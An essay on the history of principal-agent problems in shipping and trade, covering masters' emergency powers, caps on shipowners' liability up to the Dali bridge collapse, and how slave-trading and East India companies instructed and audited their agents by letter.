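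By the 1840s, Parliament had largely accepted for factors the argument that Crowder would lose in 1851 about shipmasters. The rather odd result was that a London bank was protected if it lent on a genuine bill of lading that a factor had no right to pledge, but had no claim on the shipowner if it lent on a bill that a master had signed for goods that were never loaded.

### Once the owner could answer

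The master had emergency powers because he could not ask the owner. Even in 1801 this limited his powers, since an owner in the same port could make his own decisions. Faster mail, and then the telegraph, let more owners do so under the same principle.

In *The Hamburg* (1864), the Privy Council held that a master who could reasonably expect an answer from the cargo owners within a convenient time had to try to get one before he pledged the cargo. The shipping interests called this rule new and impractical, but the judges saw nothing new in it. They said the master acted for the cargo owners only because "the owners have no means of expressing their wishes", and he had no such authority where they did have the means. In *The Karnak* (1869), the Privy Council added that courts should establish the necessity by evidence in the usual way.

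English judges also became stricter about what the master had to tell the owner. In *Kleinwort v Cassa Marittima* (1877), the Privy Council agreed with earlier rulings that news of damage and costly repairs was not enough, and that the master had to say he was about to borrow on bottomry. Otherwise, an owner who read that his ship was leaking would expect a bill but might not realize that he had a few weeks to send cheaper money before the master pledged everything for a loan at a high rate.

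The fullest example is the American case of the brigantine *Julia Blake*, which left Rio de Janeiro for New York at the end of March 1876 with 582 logs of rosewood. It lost its masts in early May and reached St Thomas, in the Caribbean, on 27 May. The master, Abraham Knowlton, had the ship repaired there and borrowed $11,600 from the Bank of St Thomas at 14 per cent, pledging the ship, the freight and the rosewood. He had telegraphed the shipowner in Nova Scotia, but he sent nothing to the Philadelphia firm that was to receive the cargo and owned most of it.

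In *The Julia Blake* (1879), the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York held the bond valid against the ship and freight but void against the rosewood. The telegraph between St Thomas and New York was open throughout. Knowlton claimed to have lost his papers, but he could have telegraphed the shipper in Rio to find out whom to contact. A twenty-word message would have cost $105, at about $5.25 a word, while the cargo was worth about $18,000.

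A reply from the cargo's owner would almost certainly have stopped the master, because rosewood does not spoil and another ship could have carried it to New York for $1,000 to $1,500. The US Supreme Court later agreed. Chief Justice Waite wrote that no "master who held the balance evenly between his two principals" could have thought himself justified in pledging the cargo for such repairs without telling its owner.

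The bank bore the cost of the mistake. With interest, the debt came to about $13,200, and the ship and freight covered only about $4,000. The Circuit Court accepted that the bank had lent in good faith, but the bank had asked only whether the security was large enough and the bond properly signed. If it had made reasonable inquiries and Knowlton had lied to it, the loan might have been upheld. This was Africanus's rule with the added requirement that the lender ask whether the master had consulted the owner.

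The bank argued that such a rule would make it harder for ships in distress to borrow. The Privy Council had already given a good answer in *The Hamburg*. A lender about to advance a large sum can ask the master whether he has written to the owners of the goods, but the owners cannot protect themselves if nobody tells them anything.

The telegraph affected powers that came from necessity much more than powers that came from appearances. Under the Factors Acts, a lender who took cotton from a factor as security did not need to ask whether the factor had wired his principal, as long as the lender acted in good faith and saw no warning signs.

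Communications can also fail. In February 1942 the steamer *Mangola* was at Batavia, now Jakarta, with flour for Singapore, which had just fallen to the Japanese. The navy had forbidden the use of the ship's radio, and an officer ashore wrongly told the master that no private messages could go out. He sailed for Australia without consulting the owners of the flour. The shipowner charged them for the return trip, arguing that the master had been their agent of necessity.

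In *Burns Philp and Company Limited v. Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947), the High Court of Australia ruled against the shipowner. The majority reasoned that the master had made the voyage home to save the ship and cargo together, not for the sake of the flour. This left open how far an honest but mistaken belief that communication was impossible could be treated as if it were true. The *Mangola* also carried goods for more than a hundred consignees, so consulting them would not have been simple even with a working telegraph.

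### What the Atlantic cable did to the price of cotton

The telegraph's effect on trade is easier to measure than its effect on masters. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, studied the cable that joined Britain and the United States on 28 July 1866. The connection makes a good natural experiment because nobody could have planned around the date, after four earlier attempts over almost ten years had failed or produced a cable that soon stopped working.

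Steinwender collected daily figures from newspapers in New York and Liverpool for the year before the cable and the year after, 604 working days in all. The figures were the price of the same grade of American cotton in both cities, the number of bales shipped and the age of the latest news from across the Atlantic.

| Daily average | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest news | 10.03 days | 1.31 days |
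| Liverpool price minus New York price, per pound of cotton | 2.56 pence | 1.65 pence |
| Exports from New York to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

After the cable, the price gap fell by 35 per cent, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93 per cent. Before the cable, New York merchants had to guess what Liverpool would pay when their cotton arrived. LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes one occasion when demand had risen in England, but New York prices and exports did not jump until a steamship brought the news on 9 October.

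The price gap fell in 1866, soon after the American Civil War, so something other than the cable might have caused the drop. But it stayed the same size when Steinwender allowed for transport costs, the supply of cotton and a month in which exporting did not pay. More convincingly, older news also went with a more erratic price gap within the periods before and after the cable, when bad weather delayed the steamships or the cable broke down. Steinwender put the gain from the telegraph at 8 per cent of the yearly value of American cotton exports, about three-quarters of it from steadier price differences.

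These large effects concern hidden information about the market. The study has no data on whether factors embezzled less or reported their sales more truthfully. They plausibly became more honest about price, because once a merchant in New York could read yesterday's Liverpool price in the newspaper, it would have been riskier for a factor in Liverpool to report a lower one and pocket the difference. But cotton prices in the two cities could have converged even if factors had cheated as much as before.

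An agent using the telegraph could still choose what to tell the owner. Knowlton reported to the owner of the *Julia Blake* by letter and telegram within days of reaching St Thomas. He wrote that heavy weather had forced him to cut away the masts to save the ship. In the New York court, the bank's lawyers conceded that the masts had been rotten when the ship left Rio and had come down in fair weather.

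## How was the owner's loss capped?

A shipowner who was fully liable for a master he could not supervise could lose far more than he had invested in the voyage. Most trading countries eventually capped the owner's liability, though the limits they set varied widely.

An invented accident makes the rules easier to compare. A ship of 400 tons is worth £5,000 and will earn £1,000 in freight when she delivers her cargo. The master carelessly runs her into another vessel, and his own ship sinks before earning anything. The owners of the other vessel and the merchants whose goods sank have claims totalling £20,000. Without a cap, the shipowner owes the full £20,000 and has also lost his ship.

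### A slave's fund and a passive investor

A Roman master could let a slave manage a fund, the *peculium*, which in law still belonged to the master. If the slave traded with it on his own initiative, his creditors could sue the master, but normally only up to the value of the fund. *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* (Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, 2020) describes firms that slaves ran in this way between the second century BC and the second century AD, some of them for several co-owners.

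The cap did not always apply. A master who appointed the slave to command a ship owed the full debt under the action against the operator. Creditors could also sue for any benefit the master had received, so if the slave borrowed money and spent it on his master's roof, the master could not plead that the fund was empty. One scholar cited by Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci argues that for this reason the master's liability was not really limited. Historians disagree about how common these businesses were. Most seem to have been small or medium-sized, which Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci attribute partly to creditors' reluctance to lend to them.

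The master's liability also depended on what he knew. The jurist Paul considered a slave who operated a ship without his master's consent. If the master knew nothing about it, creditors could claim only up to the peculium, after the master had deducted whatever the slave owed him. If he knew, he could not deduct that debt first and had to share the trading fund with the other creditors.

The medieval *commenda* instead protected a passive investor, who gave money or goods to a trader to do business with, often overseas, for a share of the profit. If the venture failed, the investor lost only what he had put in, while the trader answered for its debts with everything he owned. According to Anderson's *The Sea Corporation* (2023), the investor's risk also kept the arrangement clear of the laws against usury. The *commenda* developed into a form of French partnership and, through it, into the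 American limited partnership, but it left no direct descendant in England.

The commenda protected an investor who left the business to someone else. A shipowner appointed the master and chose the voyage, so the cap on his loss needed another basis, which on the Continent was the ship.

### Giving up the ship

Under Louis XIV's Marine Ordonnance of 1681, French owners were responsible for what their masters did, but could end that liability by abandoning the ship and her freight to the claimants, who then bore the risk that she was worth very little. In the American case *Mendell v. The Martin White* (1856), Judge Hoffman of the District Court for Northern California described a similar limit as the settled law of the Mediterranean. Lawyers disputed whether the limit covered the master's contracts as well as his wrongs. The French jurist Pothier, writing in the mid-eighteenth century, found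 the rule peculiar because every other principal was liable without limit for whatever his agent agreed to.

Owners could use abandonment even against small claims. In *Stinson v. Wyman et al* (1841), the District Court in Maine heard a merchant's claim over herring and potatoes that had spoiled on the deck of the schooner *Waldo*, a loss of $84.17. Judge Ware said that American courts had followed English common law and held owners liable in full, but that Maine's legislature had adopted a limit like the European one. If another claim from the same voyage used up the value of the ship and freight, the owners could abandon both and owe the merchant nothing.

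### From stolen bullion to a price per ton

In England, Parliament set the cap. Thomas, in *British Concepts of Limitation of Liability*, traces it to *Boucher v Lawson* (1733), in which a court held a shipowner liable for bullion that his master had taken on board in Portugal and then stolen. London shipowners petitioned Parliament, saying that they had never expected to risk more than ship and freight, and that no other trading nation treated owners so harshly. The Act of 1734 limited their liability to the value of ship and freight, but only where the master or crew had stolen the cargo without the owner's knowledge or participation.

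The Act covered very little. In the later case of *Sutton v Mitchell*, a gang plundered a ship moored in the Thames. The owner's liability was capped only because a seaman had tipped off the gang and shared the loot. If the gang had acted alone, the owner would have been liable for the full loss.

Shipowners petitioned again, and an Act of 1786 extended the cap to robbery by outsiders. It also freed owners from all liability for fire on board and for gold, jewels or watches whose value the shipper had not declared. Parliament extended the cap to collisions in 1813, with a separate fund for each accident on a voyage. Until then, the owner in the invented accident would have had no cap.

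The Merchant Shipping Act of 1854 capped claims for death and injury, but for those claims it valued the ship at no less than £15 a ton. For everything else the cap still followed the ship's actual value, which gave an advantage to owners of decaying ships. Parliament removed that advantage in 1862 by fixing the cap at £8 a ton, or £15 if the accident killed or injured anyone, regardless of the ship's condition.

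Most shipping countries follow the 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims or its later revision, which also set a cap that rises with the ship's tonnage. The United States has never joined either.

### Before or after the accident?

Congress capped shipowners' liability in 1851. *Limitation of Liability* (Allen 2000) explains that the cap equals the value of the owner's interest in the ship and its pending freight at the end of the voyage. English courts applying the 1813 Act instead valued the ship just before the collision.

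| Rule | What claimants could get in the invented accident |
|---|---|
| No cap | £20,000 |
| Peculium, with the ship as part of the fund | Whatever else the fund held, for contract claims |
| Commenda | Nothing more from the investor; £20,000 from the trader, if he had it |
| French Ordonnance, 1681 | Nothing, because the owner abandons a wreck and unearned freight |
| British Act of 1734 | £20,000, because the Act covered only theft |
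| British Act of 1813 | £6,000, the earlier value of the ship plus the expected freight |
| British Act of 1862 | £3,200, or £6,000 if anyone died or was hurt |
| US Act of 1851, as first passed | Nothing, because ship and freight are worth nothing at the end |

Claimants have £6,000 to share under the 1813 Act and nothing under the American one only because the two Acts set the valuation at different times. If the ship had reached port with £1,000 of damage and delivered her cargo, claimants under the American Act would have had £5,000 to share. The more badly the ship is damaged, the less they receive, even though their own losses are the same. The owner of a sunk ship may still collect on his hull insurance, because the US Supreme Court decided in 1886 that this money was not part of the fund.

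Congress later changed the rule for deaths, so owners of seagoing ships may have to provide up to $420 a ton for those claims, however little is left of the ship. The Act does not cap claims for removing a wreck or cleaning up an oil spill.

The choice of court could therefore greatly affect the cap. In 1914 the Supreme Court applied the American Act to the *Titanic*, a British ship, so people who sued its owner in the United States faced a cap based on the value of what remained after the sinking.

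### Why this is not a shareholder's protection

A shareholder in a company normally loses only what he paid for his shares, but the company, as principal, must pay its debts with everything it has. The maritime cap limits what the shipowner itself owes as principal, even if it could afford to pay more.

Suppose a company owns ten ships worth £5,000 each, and one of them sinks, leading to the £20,000 of claims. Limited liability protects the shareholders' personal assets, but the company still has nine ships worth £45,000, so the claimants can collect in full. If the company can also use the 1813 cap, they get £6,000. An owner can get much the same result without any maritime statute by putting each ship in a separate company. The claimants can then sue only the company that owned the sunken ship, which has no other ships.

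The maritime cap is also older than limited liability for shareholders in many places. Anderson reports that all the New England states except Rhode Island had limited shareholders' liability by 1839, that England did so after 1855, and that California did so only in 1931.

### Suing the ship

A cap on the owner's liability does not help a claimant collect what the owner still owes. An English merchant in the 1690s had to find every part-owner of a ship before he could sue. A *maritime lien* avoids this problem because it is a claim on the ship itself. The claimant brings an action *in rem* (against the thing), and the court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay him.

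J. T. Mendell, a shipmaster, sued the steamer *Martin White* itself after it ran into his vessel in San Francisco Bay and injured him. The steamer's side argued that an injured person could sue only its owners. Judge Hoffman disagreed, borrowing Judge Ware's reasoning from an earlier case that if the law limits a creditor to one fund, it would be absurd to stop him from "laying his hand on it and securing it".

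The lien attaches as soon as the claim arises, needs no registration, and survives a sale to a buyer who knows nothing about it. In American law it can exist even when the owner owes nothing. If a charterer has taken over the ship and put his own crew aboard, the owner is not liable for the crew's carelessness, but a person the crew injures can still have the ship sold.

Anderson argues that these rules made the ship an early kind of corporation. The ship could owe debts of its own. Its owners held shares, often in sixty-fourths, which they could sell without one another's consent, and they appointed a master to run it. Their losses were limited, and the ship's creditors ranked ahead of the owners' personal creditors. Anderson thinks that maritime and company lawyers faced similar problems and arrived at similar answers separately, and he does not claim that business corporations descended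 from ships.

The order of payment is the most useful part of the comparison. Maritime law generally ranks injured people and unpaid seamen ahead of other people with contracts involving the ship. A bank can charge a risky borrower more interest, but a person run down by a ship never agreed to take on the owner's credit risk. Suppose a damaged ship sells for £3,000, and the claims against it are £2,500 from people it injured and £2,000 from a supplier. Under this ranking, the injured people are paid in full and the supplier gets the remaining £500.

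| Order of payment | Injured people | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime ranking | £2,500 | £500 |
| Equal ranking, shared in proportion | £1,667 | £1,333 |
| Supplier holds security and comes first | £1,000 | £2,000 |

Companies often borrow on terms like those in the last row. Anderson suggests that company law could keep limited liability but adopt the maritime order of payment, in which the injured are paid first.

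Anderson says that the 1851 Act put into statute what was already effectively maritime law, but Judge Ware had said ten years before it that American customary law had never accepted the European cap. The priority for seamen's wages is centuries old, while Anderson claims only "over a century" for the priority of injured people. Priority also doesn't help anyone when the ship has sunk and the wreck is worth nothing.

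### How an owner loses the cap

The older statutes capped liability only for faults that occurred without the owner's "privity or knowledge". In American courts, according to Allen, the claimants must first prove that negligence, or in some cases an unfit ship, caused their loss. The owner must then prove that he neither took part in the fault nor knew of it. In a 1976 case, Farrell Lines was liable for the carelessness of its officers on the bridge but could still limit what it paid.

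An absent owner is well placed to pass this test. The masts of the *Julia Blake* were rotten when she left Rio. If they had fallen on someone, her owner in Nova Scotia could have said, perhaps truthfully, that nobody had told him about the rot.

Companies are harder to judge, because a court must decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. If every sailor's did, no company could ever use the cap. The Supreme Court settled on the knowledge of managers whose authority covers the part of the business where the loss arose. For deaths and injuries involving seagoing ships, Congress added whatever the master knew before the voyage began. In a 1959 case, Moore-McCormack Lines could not limit its liability for the deaths of seamen, because the master had known that the ship was unfit, but it could limit its liability for the same ship's cargo.

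The early version of the test rewarded ignorance. As late as 1923, an American appeals court still required that the owner's knowledge be actual. Suppose an owner under the 1813 cap suspects that his steering gear is worn. If he has it inspected, learns that it is worn and sends the ship out anyway, he owes £20,000 after the collision. If he never has it inspected, he owes £6,000, which saves him £14,000. This tempts only an owner who would rather not pay for repairs, since one who inspects and repairs will probably avoid the accident, but he is the owner the law most needs to influence.

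American courts have since closed much of this gap by considering, from 1932, what the owner should have known as well as what the owner knew. An owner who tells employees to follow safety rules must now check that they do, and an owner who could have found a defect by reasonable inspection is treated as having known about it.

Safety regulation also puts the cap at risk. The International Safety Management Code requires shipping companies to name a person ashore who monitors each ship and has direct access to top management. Allen warned in 2000 that courts might attribute everything this person knew, or should have known, to the company. Owners would then find it almost impossible to keep the cap under American law.

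The cap was already hard to keep. According to a Maritime Law Association study that Allen cites, only 166 limitation cases in the United States reached judgment between 1953 and 1996. Courts granted limitation in 63 of them, or 38 per cent, and refused it in 103. If those odds applied to the invented accident under the 1851 rule, the claimants would get about £12,400 on average from a trial, and might settle for less to avoid the risk of getting nothing. But cases that reach judgment are unlikely to be typical, so the count is weak evidence of how far the cap lowers settlements.

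Under the 1976 convention, an owner loses the cap only if he personally meant to cause the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that such a loss would probably result. Owners got a cap that lawyers call practically unbreakable, and in return claimants got limits generally higher than the American ones. An owner has less reason to avoid safety reports under this test, because he can learn of an ordinary defect without losing the cap. But he can also keep it despite being quite careless. The convention largely gave up using the cap to punish bad management and left that to inspectors and insurers.

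### The *Dali*

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power as it left Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers and blocking the port. Six days later the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to cap their liability at roughly $43.6 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. They added the ship's value of up to $90 million to about $1.1 million of freight, then subtracted at least $28 million for repairs and $19.5 million for salvage. Using the ship's value before the accident would have roughly doubled the cap.

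The companies eventually agreed to pay far more than the proposed cap. In October 2024 they agreed to pay the US government $102 million for its costs, according to Fortune (2024). They later agreed to pay $350 million to Maryland's insurer, as the ABA Journal reported, and $2.25 billion to the state. The state's settlement alone was more than fifty times the cap. In *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026), the Maryland Office of the Attorney General said it had concluded, after examining the companies' resources and insurance limits, that it could not recover more.

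No court has decided whether the cap applied. In January 2026 the judge let Synergy seek it even though Synergy was the ship's manager, not its owner (Insurance Journal, 2026). A sixteen-day trial was to start on 1 June. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the trial would have covered whether the companies were negligent, whether the ship was unseaworthy, and whether the fault was within the companies' privity. Federal investigators had traced the blackout to a single loose wire, so the outcome would have depended largely on whether managers ashore should have found it.

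The judge postponed the trial indefinitely on the day it was due to begin. The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026) reported that the companies had by then settled every death and injury claim on undisclosed terms.

On 25 August the judge dismissed most of the remaining claims, for a reason unrelated to the cap. Under a 1927 Supreme Court decision, people generally cannot recover purely financial losses from an accident that damaged someone else's property. Dockworkers who had lost work and a sugar company whose business had suffered therefore got nothing (Simpson 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). Baltimore could continue its claim for a damaged water main, and some cargo claims survived. None of the settlements includes an admission of wrongdoing.

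Two disputes were still open in late 2026. Prosecutors have charged Synergy and one of its superintendents, and WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* gives October 2027 as the trial date. Lawyers for the city and county of Baltimore argue that a conviction would prove that the companies cannot use the cap. Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that the companies are also trying to revive a lawsuit against the shipbuilder, Hyundai.

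Other owners still use the Act. In November 2026, the owners of the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt* asked to limit their liability after the tanker hit a docked river cruise ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities*.

### Do victims subsidise shipping?

The oldest argument for a cap is that people will not invest without one. Grotius, whom Anderson quotes, thought that people would avoid owning ships if they feared unlimited claims, and pointed to Holland, where trade flourished with a cap. The Dutch example is weak evidence, because Holland had many other advantages and English shipping also grew for a long time before England adopted a cap in 1734. Anderson replies that English owners already had limited liability in practice.

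The argument is more persuasive for small investors. A sixty-fourth share in the hypothetical ship costs £78, and no sensible person would risk a £20,000 claim to own one without first investigating the master and all the other owners. With a cap, a shopkeeper can put £78 into each of several ships and know roughly the most they could lose.

A known maximum also makes insurance easier to sell. The *Dali* case suggests that shipowners can now insure against claims far larger than the value of a ship. But insurers may offer so much cover partly because they expect caps to hold in most countries, so the case does not show that caps are unnecessary.

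The objection to caps is that victims bear whatever loss the owner does not pay. Suppose one voyage in a hundred ends like the invented accident, so that the average harm is £200 a voyage. With a £6,000 cap, the owner pays an average of £60 a voyage and the victims bear the other £140. The owner would then gain, on average, from a voyage that earns £100 before claims, although it does more harm than good.

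How unfair the cap is depends on who the victims are. A merchant can insure his cargo or insist on cheaper freight from a shipowner with a low cap, so a cap on cargo claims mainly changes who buys the insurance. Someone repairing a bridge has made no bargain with the owners of the ships that pass under it. The Act of 1734 covered only stolen cargo, and its supporters' arguments are fairly convincing for that case, but much less so for the collisions that Parliament added in 1813 and the deaths it added in 1854.

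Lord Denning, a senior English judge, said that limitation of liability "is not a matter of justice" but a rule of public policy. Allen attributes its survival to competition between countries. The first country to abolish the cap would put its own shipowners at a disadvantage and attract claimants from everywhere else to its courts.

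## How did owners instruct and audit agents by letter?

A cap limited what an owner could lose, but he still wanted to know what his agent was doing with the ship and the money, and he had to rely on written records to find out. He wrote orders before the ship sailed. When it came home, often a year or more later, he read the agent's journals and accounts and wrote new orders for the next voyage.

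Some of the best evidence of how owners instructed and audited agents by letter comes from the slave trade. The Royal African Company, which began in 1672 with a monopoly of English trade with West Africa, bought captive Africans and shipped them across the Atlantic for sale. Ruderman and van Waijenburg (2023) transcribed 292 letters of instruction that the company gave its captains between 1685 and 1706. They are orders for buying, confining and selling people, and the company wrote them in much the same tone as its orders about ivory and pepper.

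### The paperwork of one voyage

A board of 24 men in London ran the company through committees, including one for shipping and one for goods. Its factors stored trade goods and held captives in its fifteen to twenty forts on the African coast. The company usually hired a ship together with its captain from other merchants, under a contract called a *charterparty*.

The captain commonly sailed to Cape Mount, in what is now Liberia, and then east along the coast, exchanging European goods for gold, ivory and pepper. Each evening he had to enter the day's sales in a book that one of the company's governors had signed before the voyage, presumably to stop him from replacing it with a falsified one. At Cape Coast Castle, in modern Ghana, he showed the chief factors his account, handed over the proceeds and the unsold goods, and took a receipt.

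The owners in London could then compare the captain's book with the factors' receipt. The captain of the *Hannah*, for example, carried goods worth £2,617 14s 6d for this part of his voyage. If his book showed that he had sold £2,000 worth, the receipt should have listed the other £617 14s 6d.

The captain took captives on board at the castle, or farther east at Whydah, in modern Benin. Under the later letters, he and his officers had to count them as they arrived and every fourteen days afterward, and sign each count. The company also wanted a certificate from the surgeon or mate for every death. It refused to accept that a missing captive had died without one, because a captain could otherwise report people dead and sell them in the Caribbean for himself.

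In Barbados or Jamaica, other factors received the survivors and certified their number. In London, some captains had to hand over their own and their mates' journals before the company paid the crew. The shipping committee read the journals, and the next captain's orders could draw on them.

The East India companies worked in a similar way. According to The National Archives, the English company's directors recorded which letters they had read, sent business to committees and approved draft replies. The British Library lists a certificate in which a man at East India House, the company's headquarters, confirmed that he had received the books of the ship *Prince of Wales*. The Dutch company also traded in enslaved people, and its captains and merchants bound for Madagascar consulted the instructions and journals of earlier voyages.

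### What the orders fixed, and what they could not

The Royal African Company told a captain by letter where to go, how many people to buy and whose orders to follow. Some letters set a maximum price, such as £3 a person. The letters also included many fallback instructions. If the factors at Cape Coast Castle did not have enough captives, the captain was to go on to Whydah. If the factor at Whydah had died or left, the captain was to buy people there himself.

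One letter set the terms for a ransom in advance, which was sensible because a captain could not have written home for an answer in time. If an enemy took the ship on the way to Africa, the captain could promise up to £2,000 to get it back, and up to £3,000 on the later parts of the voyage. He had to make the payment conditional on the ship's safe arrival, so the company would owe nothing if the ship sank or a second enemy took it.

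The orders still left a good deal to the captain, who had to judge what each market would pay and when to wait for more trade. Later letters also included a general clause requiring him to do whatever most benefited the company in any situation his instructions didn't cover. That clause gave London very little to audit, because a captain could defend almost any decision as being for the company's good.

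The letters were often out of date. The captain of the *Ann and Sarah* had orders to deliver his packets to whichever of seven named men he found at James Island, in the Gambia River. Disease killed so many Europeans on the coast that London could not be sure who would still be alive.

The company could sometimes correct its orders, but only by luck. In 1689 contrary winds forced the *Speedwell*, which it had sent to the Gambia, into Plymouth. England had meanwhile declared war on France, so the company sent a postscript and a commission to seize French ships. If the wind had been fair, the captain would have sailed for Africa with peacetime orders.

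How often an owner could revise his instructions depended on how often ships sailed. The *Fame*, a Bristol slave ship described in Discovering Bristol's *Orders and agreements*, left in November 1790 and returned eleven months later, so its owners could learn from its voyages about once a year. *The Agency of Empire* (Heijmans 2018) reports that after 1690 the French company's settlement at Pondicherry, in south India, received only one company ship a year. In 1690 its director, François Martin, lent money to the local Maratha ruler in return for protection. When the ruler asked for another loan in 1693, Martin had no money left, and the Dutch lent it instead in exchange for help in taking Pondicherry.

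### How the letters changed

The Royal African Company reused whole paragraphs in its letters from one captain to the next. This repetition helps historians, because a new sentence usually reflects a new policy. Ruderman and van Waijenburg had two assistants code each letter separately and compare their results. Their database has 217 variables, 178 of which are direct commands to the captain. The letters cover about 83 per cent of the company's voyages listed for the period in the main database of transatlantic slave voyages.

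Their first finding is that the company kept revising its orders, both before and after it lost its monopoly.

| When | New command to captains | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1687, dropped by 1693 | Buy some captives on the Gold Coast to guard those from farther east | Fear of revolt on board |
| During the war of 1689–1697 | Seize French ships | War with France |
| 1693–1701 | Bring home samples of plants and grains | Search for crops to grow on the coast |
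| After 1699 | Take special care with gunpowder | The *Warrington* had blown up |
| From June 1700 | Report on the company's own factors | Loss of the monopoly in 1698 |

Commands about the treatment of captives grew from four kinds in the early letters to fifteen by the early 1700s. Captains had to wash the decks with vinegar, keep salt water out of the food and stop the sailors from abusing the captives. The company's reasons were commercial, since every death left it one fewer person to sell. One letter told a captain to pick out four or five captives who might make good sailors and mark each with an S on the right breast.

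Captains did not necessarily obey the orders the company added. The company complained that it had suffered badly from captains who let salt water get into the food, and it may have repeated some orders because captains kept ignoring them. By about 1719 it was using a printed form with blanks for the captain's and ship's names, according to the Grub Street Project, a catalogue of early printed works. One version had at least 24 numbered clauses, the third of which dealt with gunpowder.

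### Captains told to watch the factors

On 24 June 1698 the company lost its monopoly. Under a new Act of Parliament, any English merchant could trade with Africa if he paid a 10 per cent duty on the goods he exported there. The number of English slave ships more than tripled, and the number of Africans they carried across the Atlantic rose by 154 per cent.

The company's factors now had many more people to cheat with. They could sell captives or goods to the private traders, known as Ten Percenters, or tell them where trade was good. The company told its factors at Cape Coast Castle to treat these traders civilly but not to help them buy or sell. It needed a way to find out whether the factors obeyed.

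In September 1698 the company sent Joseph Baggs around its main forts to check whether the factors were helping private traders. From June 1700 it also instructed ordinary captains by letter to report any factor who neglected his duty or traded with the company's rivals. The orders soon became stricter, requiring captains to write down the particulars, hand them over in London and be ready to swear to them.

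Ruderman and van Waijenburg's second finding is that captains began inspecting the factors, who had always inspected the captains' goods and accounts and continued to do so. This was cheap for the company because its ships had to visit the forts anyway. One captain also had to find out what enslaved people were really worth in the Caribbean and report any sign that someone there was cheating the company.

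Baggs had his orders within three months, which fits Ruderman and van Waijenburg's description of the response as swift, but the standard clause took two years. The evidence that the company changed its policy is still strong, because they found no such command in the earlier letters, while checks on captains appear throughout the series.

They also argue that the company came to rely much more on its captains' judgment. They support this with a yearly score that adds up the shares of letters containing commands that suggest trust or initiative. The score rises sharply after 1698, but it includes the command to watch the factors, so it would have risen even if nothing else had changed. It also includes orders not to carry passengers home or deliver other people's letters. They count these because the company was relying on the captain where he could collude with outsiders, but such orders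 could equally show suspicion. The new open-ended orders, such as those to gather news of competitors and work out which goods sold best, are better evidence.

Whether any of this reduced cheating is unknown. Ruderman and van Waijenburg had only London's side of the correspondence and say they cannot measure how well the new instructions worked. The company had almost left the slave trade by the early 1730s and collapsed by 1750. This decline does not prove the monitoring failed, since honest factors would not have protected the company from competitors.

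### Duplicates and consultation books

The simplest safeguard against losing an important letter was to send it twice. The Royal African Company told one captain to collect duplicates of the dispatches from its factors at two African settlements and send them home from Barbados on several ships. If each ship has a one-in-ten chance of being lost, the chance of losing two copies sent on different ships is one in a hundred. Duplicates did not protect owners against false reports, which also became more likely to arrive.

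Companies also made their senior officials decide together and record what they did. In the English East India Company, the governor of a settlement met his council, and a clerk entered the business in a *consultation book*. The *Appendix Minutes of Evidence Taken of The Trials of Warren Hastings* reprints an entry from Fort William, in Calcutta, for 17 January 1765, a few months before Clive landed. It names the president, John Spencer, and the others present, then copies a letter from the commander of the army, who assured them that he had followed their orders strictly and tried not to commit the Company too far in its dealings with the Mughal emperor.

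An entry like this made it harder for a councillor to claim later that he had been absent or had never seen the letter. It could also remain useful for a long time. Hastings's trial began in 1788, 23 years after the meeting.

The directors could also compare the book with the council's letters. In August 1775 the council appointed Francis Fowke as its representative at Benares, and in September it wrote to London about him. *Extracts from the Records at the East India House*, printed in 1782, prints the minutes of the meeting and the relevant paragraph of the letter one after the other. By then the council had recalled Fowke, appointed him again and recalled him a second time.

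When councillors disagreed, the directors could hear more than one side. In 1774 the council in Bengal split over political affairs, and on 21 November it wrote home about its differences. The letter, which survives in the National Library of India's *Extract of Letters from the Governor-General and Council, in Their Secret Department*, reached London 215 days later, on 24 June 1775. If the directors had replied the same day and their answer had travelled at the same speed, it would have arrived in late January 1776, after the councillors had worked together for fourteen months without a ruling. The directors also recorded their own disagreements, which AM Digital lists in its *Index to Dissents to Court Minutes, 1764-1858*.

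A council was a poor check when all its members wanted the same thing. Clive's committee kept an honest record of why it set up the salt Society, which the directors could read, but few senior officials had any reason to object to the Society because they had shares in it.

The directors could be unable to judge a council's decisions even when the council had no private interest in them. In 1701, Martin and his council at Pondicherry sent soldiers against a neighboring ruler whose men were raiding the area, rather than send him gifts, because they thought he would only demand more. After the nawab of Arcot conquered the nearby fortress of Senji in 1714, a later director at Pondicherry, Dulivier, sent him 9,000 livres to protect the company's villages. The nawab thought it too little, and soldiers soon arrived to claim a village that earned the company 6,000 livres a year. An auditor in France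 could check that Dulivier had spent the 9,000 livres, but he would have had trouble telling whether 12,000 would have saved the village. He also had to rely largely on what Martin and Dulivier chose to write about their negotiations.

### Books that balance

Account books seem less open to interpretation. Under *double-entry bookkeeping*, a clerk records each transaction in two accounts. If he exchanges £50 of cloth for £50 of pepper, he takes £50 off the cloth account and adds £50 to the pepper account. The totals should match, so an auditor thousands of miles away can find a missing entry or an arithmetic mistake without seeing the goods.

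An owner could not easily detect a false price. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded with Indigenous hunters for furs in what is now Canada, had this problem. Ruderman and van Waijenburg point out that the company had no steady supply of passing captains to question, so it had to rely on account books and other second-hand evidence to catch dishonest employees.

Suppose a factor at a company trading post starts the year with £1,000 of trade goods. He trades £600 of them for furs, records £700 in the books and keeps the £100 difference in goods for himself.

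| | What happened | What the factor wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Goods at the start | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Goods paid for furs | £600 | £700 |
| Goods the factor kept | £100 | £0 |
| Goods left on the shelf | £300 | £300 |

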